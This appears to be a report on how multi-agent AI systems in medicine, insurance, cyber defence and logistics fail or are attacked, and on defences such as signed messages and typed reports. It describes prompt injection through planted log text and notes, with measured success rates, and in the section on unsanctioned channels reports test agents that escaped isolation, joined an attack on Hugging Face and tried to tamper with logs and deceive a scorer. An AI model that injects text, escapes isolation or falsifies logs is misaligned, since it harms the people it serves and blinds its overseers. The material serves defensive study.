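### Agreement without an attacker

Medical agents can also reach a false consensus on their own. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six multi-agent designs on questions about medical texts and images. A separate model audited 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure without changing what the agents did.

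In 98.42% of cases, at least one audit found agents repeating their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence. In 16.63%, an agent reported something that the text or image did not support, and later agents often built on it. In one pathology case, an agent mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and later discussion amplified the error. The final answer gave undue weight to an agent's role in 28.76% of cases and suppressed a correct minority view in 5.11%.

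The auditing model was somewhat too strict, as medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 flagged failures they checked. Even so, the repetition was so common that agreement between agents should count for little as evidence.

Undue weight given to certain roles became more common as a discussion continued, rising from 35.30% at the first attempt to combine the agents' views to 68.75% at the third. The cases that needed a third attempt may have been harder. Still, a clinician who receives only the final recommendation could easily mistake the agents' deference to those roles for independent agreement. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the dissenting views and unresolved doubts, which would also help them notice a planted note that only some agents had questioned.

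### A false diagnosis in later records

The table continues the newborn example with invented but plausible consequences. A clinician has accepted the false recommendation.

| Stage | What happens | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The agents advise reassurance | The mother's test result, if the clinician looks it up |
| Order | Nobody orders zidovudine | A rule that expects a decision on the drug for every exposed newborn |
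| Pharmacy | No prescription arrives | Nothing, because the pharmacy's checks never run |
| Billing | An agent bills for a routine visit | Nothing, because the bill matches the record |
| Later records | A summary for the next clinic says "low risk, reassured" | A later HIV test |

A pharmacist might question a wrong drug or dose, but would have no prescription to check if none was written. The treatment also has to start soon after birth, so correcting the record a few weeks later would be too late to prevent infection. The hospital can catch the omission earlier if ordinary software looks for exposed newborns who have neither an order nor a documented reason for not having one.

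A false finding can also affect several decisions at once. Athni gives the example of an agent that reads X-rays in an emergency department and labels a complex fracture as simple. A second agent uses the label to assign rooms, and a third uses it to allocate staff. Their decisions agree only because both rely on the same wrong label. Athni recommends that a radiologist review the images before and after the agent classifies them.

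The error may then spread beyond the hospital. From 2027, if a patient agrees, many American insurers must be able to send the patient's next insurer five years of claims, clinical data and some past approvals. This helps people continue their treatment when they change plans, but the new insurer could also receive the false diagnosis without the note that caused it.

### A false approval or refusal

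In another invented case, a clinic asks an insurer to approve a $30,000 back operation. The insurer replies that it has received the request, but the clinic's agent records the operation as approved. A scheduling agent books the operating room, the surgeon operates, and a billing agent submits the claim. The insurer finds no approval and refuses to pay, so the hospital or the patient has to pay.

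A false refusal may be harder to discover because the clinic cancels the operation and never submits a claim, so the insurer has no reason to check whether the clinic's record differs from its own. Meanwhile, the patient waits in pain or gives up on treatment.

An insurance approval is easier to verify than a diagnosis because the insurer has a definitive record of its decision. The clinic can check that record before it books or cancels an operation. The check should cover the patient, the procedure and the approval's expiry date, since a genuine approval for one procedure could otherwise appear to cover another.

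### The electronic interfaces due in January 2027

A federal rule will make this check easier for many clinics. CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, requires certain insurers to offer an electronic interface for approval requests, generally from 1 January 2027. The rule covers private Medicare Advantage plans, the public programmes for people on low incomes and for children, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs* explains that it does not apply to original Medicare or to employers' plans. The rule also excludes drugs, although CMS (2026) proposed adding them in April.

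ExecutiveGov's *ONC, CMS Open Prior Authorization Testing Sprints* (2026) describes three steps in the exchange. When a clinician orders a treatment, the interface shows whether the treatment needs approval. It then collects the documents that the insurer requires, and lastly sends the request and returns the answer. The insurer can approve the request, refuse it or ask for more information. An approval must state when or under what circumstances it ends, and a refusal must give a specific reason. Most of the plans covered must decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days.

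Many insurers may miss the deadline. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reported in mid-November that few were prepared. That month, federal agencies were still recruiting companies to test the whole exchange. Each round of testing takes 10 to 12 weeks, so the first will end after the deadline.

None of the three steps needs a language model, but agents that use one can also read free text. A clinic's agent can search years of notes for evidence that the patient has already tried physiotherapy, and an insurer's agent can judge whether that evidence meets the coverage rules. PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports that insurers already use AI in decisions about which treatments to approve in advance.

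False information is most likely to enter at those two points. If the clinic's agent relies on a planted note, the interface will deliver a correctly formatted request that contains a false statement. The reply carries less risk because it states the decision in a standard form, so ordinary software can copy the decision and end date into the patient's record without an agent rephrasing them.

Telephone calls offer less protection because an agent has to turn speech into a record. SuperDial says its successful calls to insurers' automated systems take about four minutes per attempt, compared with at least 17 when a person answers. It also says it replaces calls with electronic transactions wherever these can supply the answer, which is safer if the connection identifies both parties.

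None of the four medical experiments above measured whether false information can change a coverage decision. The defence by Sakib and colleagues might suit an insurer, whose job is to compare a request with the patient's findings. But the defence treats those findings as true, even though a dishonest clinic seeking approval supplies them itself. The required reason for a refusal could also show such a clinic what to change before it tries again. An insurer can limit this by getting test results directly from the laboratory and flagging findings that change between requests.

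### Patient privacy

A clinical discussion among agents can expose a patient's whole record to all of them, even if each needs only part of it. In the experiments by Sakib and colleagues, every agent read the full record. If one agent runs on an outside company's servers, the whole record goes there, and copies may remain in logs and shared memory after the discussion ends.

Athni warns that a compromised agent could also obtain patient data by asking other agents for it. These concerns are based largely on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where people were behind many of the most striking conversations. The commentary is therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often hospital agents leak data.

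The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) generally bars hospitals and insurers from disclosing more patient information than a purpose requires. This limit applies to requests for payment or insurance approval, but not to records a hospital sends to another provider for treatment. A clinic's agent that attaches a patient's entire history to a request for a knee scan could break the rule even if the message is encrypted and reaches the right insurer.

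The new interfaces will also move more data automatically. Insurers must share claims and clinical data with doctors in their network who are treating the patient, unless the patient opts out. A clinic may receive records it did not ask for, and should decide which of its agents can read them.

### Rules in force in late 2026

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic patient information whether a person or an AI agent handles it. It requires hospitals and insurers to control access, record activity, protect data from improper changes and verify who is seeking access. A vendor that processes patient data for a hospital also has direct duties under the rule. The government has proposed a stricter version, but it was still a proposal on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *Medicare And Cybersecurity Changes To Prepare For In 2027* (2026).

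The federal office that certifies American health record software is also loosening its requirements for decision-support tools. It published a final rule on 28 October, described in National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), under which certified products will no longer have to provide standard information about the sources behind these tools or meet the risk-management requirements. That information helped hospitals judge a tool as a whole, but it would not have shown who wrote a particular sentence in a patient's record. The rule keeps the criteria for privacy, security and electronic insurance approval.

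The Food and Drug Administration regulates some clinical software as medical devices. US law exempts certain decision-support tools if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This condition may be harder to meet if a system's final summary omits the agents' disagreements and sources, so including them could help with both regulation and security.

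In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process health data only on specific grounds, such as providing care. Software intended to guide diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device, and its maker must show that it is safe before selling it. The EU's AI Act will add record-keeping and human oversight duties for many of these products, but those duties did not yet apply in late 2026. An agent that only handles insurance paperwork generally falls outside the device rules in the EU and the United States, even though a wrong refusal can delay treatment, just as a wrong diagnosis can.

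## Alerts and containment orders in cyber defence

A security team works from logs, alerts, emails and files, almost all of which contain something the attacker wrote. The record of a failed login contains whatever username the attacker typed, and a phishing email reaches the investigating agent exactly as the attacker wrote it. The defenders cannot discard this material because it is their evidence.

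### From an alert to a containment order

Most large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches the network and decides which alerts matter. The centre receives far more alerts than its staff can read, most of them false or trivial. In this invented example, an intruder has taken over workstation 212 in a hospital and is copying patient files to an outside server. Four agents handle the resulting alert.

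| Agent | What it reads | Message it sends | What a false version could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts and log entries | Workstation 212 needs investigation | Nobody looks any further |
| Investigation | Logs, emails and files from the workstation | An unknown program is sending patient files to an outside server | Suspicion falls on the wrong machine |
| Decision | The findings, and what each machine is used for | Disconnect workstation 212 | A healthy machine goes offline |
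| Containment | The order | Workstation 212 is offline | The team closes the case while the intruder is still connected |

The intruder can write text that the first two agents read, while the decision agent sees only their findings.

*AgentSOC* (2026) describes a prototype with a similar path. It converts alerts from different tools into one format, adds information about the machines involved, predicts the intruder's next moves and ranks the possible responses by safety and cost. It also discards explanations that do not fit the organisation's network. That check would catch a claim about a nonexistent connection but would probably miss a plausible lie about a real machine.

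### Text planted in logs

Planting text in a log takes an attacker almost no effort, because the defender's own systems record whatever they receive. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how well this form of prompt injection works. The researchers generated artificial log entries and added misleading text to the malicious ones, using only fields that a remote attacker controls. GPT-4o mini then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, averaged over four kinds of text.

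| Task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, and suspicious words filtered | Marked, and output limited to fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the event | 21% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Summarise it | 38% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| Recommend a response | 21% | 13% | 9% | 8% |

Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the type of text. Blunt commands mostly failed, while false claims of authority and imitations of trusted output succeeded much more often. Without a defence, the most effective type distorted nearly all the summaries.

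The planted text usually led the model to leave the attack out of its summary or play it down, and seldom to call it harmless outright. A monitor that searched for false "harmless" verdicts would therefore have missed nearly all the cases where the planted text worked. Pandey and Bhujang propose that the model cite the log fields behind any reassuring judgment, and that it recommend inaction only when software can check the evidence.

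The researchers tested one small, old model on artificial logs, and their attacker could not learn from failed attempts. Current models may resist better. Old measurements can badly underestimate resistance. The researchers wrote a simple program to imitate the analyst, based on earlier published results. It predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended classifier, but none succeeded against the real model.

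A dedicated filter can catch more of the planted text. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a filter placed in front of the model raised the share of injections detected from 25.0% to 94.5%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless text. The researchers built the test collection themselves. At that detection rate, an attacker who sent 20 variations would still have a 68% chance of getting at least one past the filter, if the filter's chance of catching each one were independent of the others.

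### What each error costs a hospital

Suppose an alert names the server that stores the hospital's X-rays. Disconnecting it for four hours delays treatment and costs $60,000, whether or not the server is infected. If it is infected and stays connected, the intruder encrypts the hospital's files, which costs $2 million. These figures are invented, and they assume that disconnecting the server stops the attack. If p is the probability that the server is infected, disconnecting it is worthwhile when:

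p × $2,000,000 > $60,000, or p > 3%

A leak has a cost too. Suppose the team normally stops 90% of such intrusions in time, but only 50% when the intruder reads the first alert and moves faster. The leak then raises the expected loss per intrusion from $200,000 to $1 million.

| Compromised message | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| False all-clear | The intruder stays and encrypts the files | $2 million |
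| False alarm | A healthy server is offline for four hours | $60,000 |
| Leaked alert | The intruder acts before the containment order | $800,000 on average |

A single false all-clear does more damage than a single false alarm, but false alarms are easier to repeat. A sensible agent with a 3% threshold disconnects the server even when the alert is probably wrong, and an attacker can exploit that caution. Forged alerts about ten similar servers would cost the hospital $600,000 without any intrusion.

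A milder response, such as blocking one outside address, is worthwhile at a lower probability of attack. If it costs $2,000 and works as well, the threshold is 0.1%, and a false alarm does little harm. Financial cost is a poor basis for decisions about machines that patients depend on directly, such as intensive care monitors, so a person should probably make those decisions.

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test that requires an agent to justify containment by weighing data security, availability and continuity of operations, to cite log records, and to predict what will happen if nobody acts.

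### Containing too much, or the wrong machine

An agent's accuracy in sorting alerts is a poor predictor of how it will use its authority to order containment. *OpenSec* (2026) points out that a model could classify 94% of alerts correctly and still order containment for almost all of them. In its simulated incidents, GPT-5.2 ordered containment at the fourth step, before the attacker had begun to spread, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode first. The timing alone does not show which model did better, because early containment is good if the target is right. The researchers expect attackers to plant text to provoke false containment.

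In 134 episodes on a test network, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) measured losses to the attacker separately from disruption caused by the defender's own countermeasures. The defender with the smallest losses also caused the most disruption. A version meant for noisy alerts had the best overall result, largely because it interfered less.

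*The MAL Simulator* (2026) tested five factors, including the attacker's strategy and point of entry. Only alert errors, at a false-positive and false-negative rate of just 1%, significantly changed the defenders' results. These errors were random, whereas an attacker would choose which alerts to falsify.

A containment order for the wrong machine can combine the harms of a false alarm and a false all-clear, because it takes a healthy machine offline and leaves the compromised one connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the agent standing in for the team leader contained one gateway, vpn-gw-1, although the intruder was using another, vpn-gw-2. An analyst agent objected, cited the evidence and asked for vpn-gw-2 to be contained. The leader replied that it could not authorise a change of target, so vpn-gw-2 stayed connected.

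No attacker interfered with these messages. The analyst had the right answer but no authority to act on it, and the agent that could have acted treated the earlier decision as fixed. The structured field in the analyst's final record still listed vpn-gw-1 as the contained machine, although the written account named vpn-gw-2. Software that read only the structured field would have repeated the mistake.

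### Language models and trained defenders in CAGE 4

CAGE Challenge 4 is a competition in which five agents defend a simulated network with a headquarters, a contractor and two deployed sites. Each agent sees only its own part of the network. Most entrants use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, added agents based on language models and put them in a team with reinforcement learning agents.

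The simulation lets each agent broadcast eight bits per step but does not define their meaning. Castro and colleagues gave them this format:

| Bits | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Which agents' areas malicious activity has come from | 00001: agent 4's area |
| 5 and 6 | The worst compromise found in the sender's own area, from none (00) to administrator access (11) | 10: an intruder has a user's access |
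| 7 | Whether the sender is busy with an earlier action | 1: busy |

The score adds up penalties, mostly for services that the network's simulated users cannot reach, so a number closer to zero is better. Against several kinds of attacker, teams trained by reinforcement learning averaged −493 and teams based on GPT-4o mini averaged −2,547. The reinforcement learning teams finished in 45 seconds on average, not counting training, while the GPT-4o mini teams took 78 minutes.

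The language models needed no training in the simulation, gave a reason for each action, and could change strategy when someone rewrote their instructions. In the mixed team, the language-model agent tended to set decoys and investigate, and avoided restoring machines, which takes them out of service. The trained agent mostly watched, waited and removed malicious processes.

The scoring may undervalue the language models because it penalises lost service but ignores stolen data. Even so, they scored worse than no defenders at all against one attacker that focused on disruption.

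The language-model agent sometimes misread intact messages. For example, it mistook a warning from agent 3 for one from agent 4. The eight bits leave no room for an explanation that might have exposed the mistake.

Castro and colleagues ran only two episodes per arrangement, and the models they used are now old. Rice, Park and Kwasinski found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that the scores of two identical defenders could differ by up to 14.9 points over 100 episodes purely by chance. The gap between the trained teams and the language models is far too large to be explained by chance, but small differences between attackers are less reliable. Castro and colleagues also ran no comparison without messages, so their results do not show how much the messages helped.

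### Lost, altered and leaked warnings

No published CAGE 4 experiment seems to have involved forging or suppressing these messages. *Trident* (2026) trained an attacker to adapt to the defenders, whose losses rose severalfold, but the attacker did not target the messages. The likely effect of tampering has to be inferred from related experiments.

Messages between defenders might have little effect in the standard simulation. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) observe that each attacker mostly stays in its own area, so the defenders have little need to communicate. To study messages, the researchers made an attacker search other areas half the time and gave the defenders a strategy built around decoys. Eight-bit warnings then brought some benefit.

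Defenders can learn to use much shorter messages. In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Contractor, Li and Al Mallah (2025) trained agents in a simpler simulation to send one another a single bit. In the largest network, these agents averaged a penalty of 26.4, compared with 43.4 for agents trained on information about the whole network. Longer messages did not improve the result.

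This design reduces network traffic but would be easy to abuse. An agent with nothing to report sends nothing, so other agents cannot tell when a warning has been blocked. Receiving a message also allows an agent to start a resource-intensive investigation, so one forged bit could keep it busy for no reason. The messages travel over the network under attack, where an intruder may be able to reach them. Contractor and colleagues did not test any of these attacks.

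The best measurement of the harm from lost orders comes from CAGE 4, where the simulator discards any new order to an agent that is still busy with a multi-step action, without an error message. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor that had perfect information about which machines were compromised and ordered the agents to restore them. They tested it with two well-known trained defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against an attacker that concentrated on disruption.

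| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score without a supervisor | −1,116 | −843 |
| Orders carried out when sent immediately | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out when the supervisor waited for a free agent | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Points gained per episode by waiting | 172.7 | 316.3 |

The supervisor did not detect that an order had failed, and sent the agent no further orders for at least 32 steps. Part of the gain from waiting therefore comes from avoiding the harm caused by treating a failed order as successful. A small part comes from the scoring, which deducts a point for every restore order, even a discarded one.

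An attacker who blocked containment orders would exploit the same weakness. The standard record would not help an investigator much, because it shows a discarded order as "Sleep" and omits the order itself. A log needs to record both what the supervisor requested and what the agent did.

The nearest experiment on false reports involves guarding a physical perimeter. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), one compromised defender reports an intruder 10 units from its true position. The others keep whichever report has the later observation time, so a newer false report replaces an older true one, no matter how many defenders had confirmed the true one.

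Leaked warnings can be just as useful to an attacker. Suppose an intruder with administrator access to a machine reads the example message in the table of bits, sent by the agent defending that area. The intruder learns that the agent has found only a user-level intrusion, so the deeper access is still undetected, and that the agent is busy and cannot respond yet. In the design by Singh and colleagues, the warning identifies the machine that has just touched a decoy. An intruder who recognised their own machine would know to avoid whatever they had just touched.

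### What a typed report stops

A safer way to connect a language model to containment is to accept only a structured report with fixed fields. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, built a system in which ordinary software makes three checks:

1. The final answer contains a report with every required field, including whether the agent has confirmed an attack.
2. The requested action is on the agent's list of permitted actions.
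3. The target appears in the evidence that the agent retrieved.

The software enforced the first two checks during the experiments, and the researchers made the third afterwards. One agent looked for connections to an attacker's control server, and the other looked for stolen data leaving the network. The only action the researchers tested was blocking a network connection. The table shows the results of 18 simulated attacks.

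| Outcome | Trials | Infected machines | Stolen files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid report, connection blocked | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Report failed validation | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Valid report, no action | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The last two columns give the figures for each trial. Each successful block targeted the attacker's server and came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. GPT-5.2 contained all six attacks it faced, Claude 3.5 Haiku five of six and GPT-4o mini two of six.

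In the four validation failures, the model's final answer contained no usable report. Rejecting it prevented an unsupported action but also let the attack run to the end. For the hospital, this is a false all-clear unless the rejection alerts a person or starts a conventional response.

The researchers planned 36 runs but excluded half of them because the model providers rejected the requests before they reached an agent. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring the agents' decisions, but a hospital would have to count a model it cannot reach as a failed defence.

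The first two checks stop a planted log entry from making the agent delete files or run a program, since neither action is on the list. They do not stop a permitted action against the wrong target. The third check would catch a target the model invented, but it would miss a healthy machine, which an attacker can make appear in the logs.

In one trial, the same outside address received harmless monitoring traffic on one port and the attacker's connection on another. The agent named the right port, but a report that named the other would have passed all three checks and cut off the monitoring.

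A false report of "no attack" would also pass. Barbieri and colleagues did not test planted text. They also included no runs without an attack, so they could not measure the rate of false alarms. They did not compare the system with one that accepts free text, which would show how much the structured report contributes.

Further checks can catch some bad targets. The system in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* prevents the model from writing its own commands. In live tests with three attack chains, the system stopped orders whose target was imprecise or that had drifted from their original purpose.

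### Messages outside the permitted channels

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and its partner Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The developer Simon Willison notes that the board was built on a server for software packages. A diagram of permitted links cannot prove that agents are isolated, because any service that two agents can both read and write may carry messages. Investigators used the stored messages and transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had done. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents had also tried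 to tamper with logs while trying to deceive the test's scorer. Logs are much stronger evidence if the agents being logged cannot change them.

### Live use and official guidance

Rice and colleagues note that security teams already use fixed rules to isolate or rebuild machines without human approval, but know of no automated defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

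Language-model products such as Microsoft Security Copilot already read security data for analysts, and *OpenSec* cites a count of more than 50 start-ups selling agents for security operations. These facts show that there is a market, but not how often such agents order containment by themselves or how often they are wrong. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet put firm limits on their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

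In May, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), published joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers agents in general, including those used for defence. As quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency.

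For the hospital, this would mean letting an agent block one outside address for an hour, but requiring a person's approval before it disconnects the X-ray server. Reversibility helps only with false alarms, because a false all-clear leaves no action to reverse. The hospital therefore also needs someone to reopen a random sample of closed alerts and read the original logs instead of the agents' summaries.

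## Authenticating messages and limiting what they can trigger

The builder of a multi-agent workflow can start by making each agent prove its identity and making any change to a message detectable. A genuine message can still be wrong, so the builder also has to limit what any message can trigger. Identity comes first because a rule such as "the planning agent may move 300 cartons a day" gives little protection if anyone can claim to be the planning agent.

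### Proving which agent is on the other end

If the medical wholesaler wants to book trucks through a carrier's agent over A2A, its software relies on the carrier's agent card to reach that agent and log in. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, anyone who alters the card can redirect requests to another host, remove the login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks.

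An encrypted web connection can prove that the card came from the carrier's website, but only while the connection lasts. A signature stays with the card, so the wholesaler can still check it after storing the card or receiving it from a directory. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 of A2A had a field for signatures, and version 1.0 specified how to create and check them.

The carrier's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that both sides work from identical text. It leaves out the signature field, signs the rest with a private key and names the key it used. The wholesaler's software rebuilds the same text and checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature may include a web address for that public key, but the wholesaler should not trust that address, because an attacker who replaces the whole card can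 sign the replacement with their own key and link to that key. The wholesaler needs to get the carrier's key, or its location, from a source it already trusts, such as their contract.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a form of identity verification. Ghumare is more careful, advising builders to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. A valid signature doesn't make the card's text safe, because the owner of a genuine key can still hide instructions in the descriptions of what the agent does, and the client's model may read them.

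The carrier needs proof of the wholesaler's identity too. Mutual TLS provides it by having both sides present a certificate, whereas on most websites only the server does. A2A also supports OAuth, a standard in which a login service issues a token that lists what its holder may do. Each token should name the service it is meant for. Otherwise a dishonest carrier could use the token it received from the wholesaler's agent to log in to the wholesaler's warehouse system.

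Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. A thief can use a token that expires after ten minutes for ten minutes at most, while a password stolen from a configuration file may work for years. However, the agents then depend on the login service, and a long outage would stop them all.

A company can also revoke a credential before it expires, but the revocation takes effect only when recipients learn of it. If the carrier updates its list of revoked keys every hour, it may accept a stolen key for up to an hour after the company revokes it. Yang and colleagues add that revocation may not recover permissions, credentials or records that the agent has already passed on. The company therefore needs a list of what each agent has delegated. Each agent should also have its own credential, so that staff can cancel one without stopping the others.

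### A stock-transfer request, field by field

In this invented example, the wholesaler's planning agent asks the southern depot's agent to send gloves to the northern depot.

| Field | Value | What it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | Stock transfer, version 1 | Commands that the depot agent should never accept |
| Message number | M-48213 | A second transfer from a copy of the same request |
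| Task number | T-7705 | Reuse of a genuine request in another task |
| Sender | Planning agent, key P-11 | Another agent or an outsider posing as the planner |
| Recipient | Southern depot agent | Redirection of the request to a different depot |
| Valid | 17 November 2026, 10:00 to 10:05 UTC | Late release of a request that someone held back |
| Goods | Gloves, medium, 200 cartons | Confusion between cartons and single boxes |
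| Route | Depot S to depot N | A false delivery address, since the address comes from the depot record |
| Permission | G-310: up to 300 cartons a day between the company's depots | A transfer larger than the planner may order |
| Origin | Email E-9921, not verified | An unchecked claim that looks like a checked one |
| Signature | Computed from every field above | Unnoticed changes to any of them |

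The depot's ordinary software should check these fields before a language model sees the request:

1. It verifies the signature with the public key on file for the planning agent, and confirms that nobody has revoked the key.
2. It confirms that the request is for this depot, belongs to an open task and has not expired.
3. It looks for the message number among the requests it has already handled.
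4. It compares the transfer with the planner's permission, counting any earlier transfers that day.
5. It saves the message number and the transfer in a single step, so that two copies arriving together cannot both succeed.

The expiry time keeps the list of old message numbers short. If the two agents' clocks can differ by up to 30 seconds, the depot has to store each number for up to five and a half minutes. At 100 messages a second, that is 33,000 numbers. Without an expiry time, it would have to store every number forever. But if messages expire too soon, the depot will reject genuine requests that waited in a queue.

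Replay protection also has to allow for legitimate retries. If the planning agent gets no answer, it should send exactly the same message again, and the depot should return its earlier answer without moving more stock. If the agent instead sent a new request with a new number, both requests could pass the signature and replay checks, and only the daily limit of 300 would stop the depot from sending 400 cartons.

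A2A supplies the message and task numbers, but its signature procedure covers the agent card, not individual messages. An encrypted connection protects a request sent directly between two agents. If an orchestrator relays the request, it could change the quantity before passing it on, so the message needs to include the planner's own signature.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents should ignore fields they do not recognise, so a depot agent that did not know about the added expiry field would carry out an expired request as usual. The wholesaler can define the extra fields as an extension and mark it as required on the depot agent's card, so that a missing extension causes an error.

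### What a valid request can still do

Even if every field passes, the email that prompted the request may be false, and an intruder who controls the planning agent can use its key to sign any request the agent is permitted to make. A signature also does not keep the request secret or stop anyone from blocking it, so the planner should treat the transfer as failed if it receives no reply.

Messages that are each valid can also mislead when taken together. Yang and colleagues describe two compromised agents that hide signals to each other in messages that follow the protocol. If both agents then recommend the transfer, their signatures prove that each sent a recommendation, but not that the two decided independently.

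The same survey proposes judging a protection by which attack path it blocks, what it can observe, when it can intervene, what it has to trust and what it can repair. The signed request blocks tampering between the planner and the depot before any stock moves. The depot sees only the request's fields and has to trust the planner's key, and the signature does not help it repair a wrong transfer.

### Carrying the origin of a claim forward

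Suppose the email from the northern depot reads, "We're down to about 40 cartons, though we haven't counted this morning's delivery." The intake agent summarises this as "Northern depot has 40 cartons." The planning agent subtracts 40 from the depot's target of 240 and requests 200. If the morning's delivery contained 300 cartons, the depot needed none, but the request doesn't mention the uncounted delivery.

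To keep the doubt visible, the intake agent can pass on the number together with the original sentence, the email's number and the status "not verified". Ordinary software should attach the email's number and the status, because an agent that the email has misled might leave them out. When another agent calculates with the figure, the software gives the result the weakest status among its inputs:

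status of 200 = weakest of (status of 240, status of 40) = not verified

Only independent evidence, such as a reading from the depot's stock scanner, should raise the status. Repetition by other agents should not.

Under this rule, one unverified figure in a weekly plan may lead the software to mark the whole plan as unverified, and staff will learn to ignore the label. It helps to label each value separately and to specify which actions an unverified value can trigger. For example, an unverified stock figure might be enough for a transfer of 20 cartons but not 200.

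A2A has no such rule built in, but an example in its specification shows how an extension could carry part of the information. In the example, a report includes a list of sources, with each source's title, address, date of access and relevant text. An agent could still cite the wrong source or invent a quotation, so the recipient's software should open the email and look for the quoted sentence. This check confirms what the email said, but the email may still be false.

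Yang and colleagues describe Maris, a system that routes messages and tool calls through checkpoints, where software applies written policies. It protects only the traffic that passes through those checkpoints. They note that information is harder to control once an agent has reworded it.

Labels also help less if the only safeguard is a model reading them. In the log experiment by Pandey and Bhujang, marking fields as untrusted helped much less when the model wrote a summary than when it classified an event. Software that refuses a large transfer because of an "unverified" label would not depend on how the model treats the label, but that experiment did not test such a rule. Strict rules can also reduce accuracy. The clinical check by Sakib and colleagues discarded true notes that it could not confirm.

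### Limiting permissions and message types

Jing and colleagues argue that an agent should treat a message from another agent as a limited contribution to its work, and that the system's structure, rather than instructions in a prompt, should enforce this limit. In the glove transfer, a request from the planner is therefore never enough to justify an action.

Suppose the planner delegates the booking of a truck to a transport agent. The transport agent should receive only the permissions that the planner has and the task needs:

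delegated permission = planner's permission ∩ task's needs

The symbol ∩ means whatever appears in both. If the planner may spend $2,000 a day on trucks and this trip costs $600, the transport agent may spend $600 on this trip. The transport agent can pass on all or part of that permission but cannot enlarge it. If a planted instruction tells the transport agent to book five trucks, the booking system will refuse.

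The hard part is preserving the purpose of a permission when agents keep rewording the task. In their survey, Yang and colleagues cite two emerging designs that address this, though they consider the underlying problem unsolved. Agentic JWT ties each authorisation to the user's intent and the workflow, and SentinelAgent checks a whole chain of delegations.

Fixed message types limit what an agent can request. The depot agent might accept only transfer, stock count and cancellation messages. A free-text "notes" field would weaken this protection if the depot's language model read it, so the software should show notes only to people.

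### Caps, second sources and separate checks

A cap limits the loss even when nobody knows which message is false. But a cap on each agent may not be enough. If ten agents can each send 300 cartons a day and all read the same false depot record, they can send 3,000 cartons a day to the wrong place. The wholesaler also needs a cap on how much any one destination can receive. Limits on the number of requests matter too, because an attacker can split a large transfer into many small ones.

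Changes to standing records need stricter rules than single orders, because a false depot address misdirects every later shipment. The software should require confirmation from a second source that staff chose in advance before it changes an address, a bank account or a list of permissions.

The safety check should also be separate from the final decision, unlike in the trading system where Na and colleagues attacked the risk manager. The wholesaler could let the planning agent propose transfers but not approve them, and give the approval check to software that cannot start transfers itself. An attacker who took over only the check could then stop deliveries but not redirect them. Na and colleagues did not test this division, so its expected benefit is inferred from their results.

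The table gives the closest measurements of these limits. They come from different domains and cannot be ranked against one another.

| Limit | Measured benefit | Measured cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tool (Lupinacci and colleagues) | A malicious command passed between agents failed with all three models | It succeeded with all three when the tool had an unnecessary option for running commands |
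| Fixed output choices, added to untrusted labels (Pandey and Bhujang) | Planted text succeeded in 16% of summaries instead of 31% | It succeeded in 12% of classifications instead of 8% |
| Spending cap (Long and colleagues) | The highest cost fell by 45% with untrained Qwen agents | The effect on average cost is unclear, and the test had no attacker |
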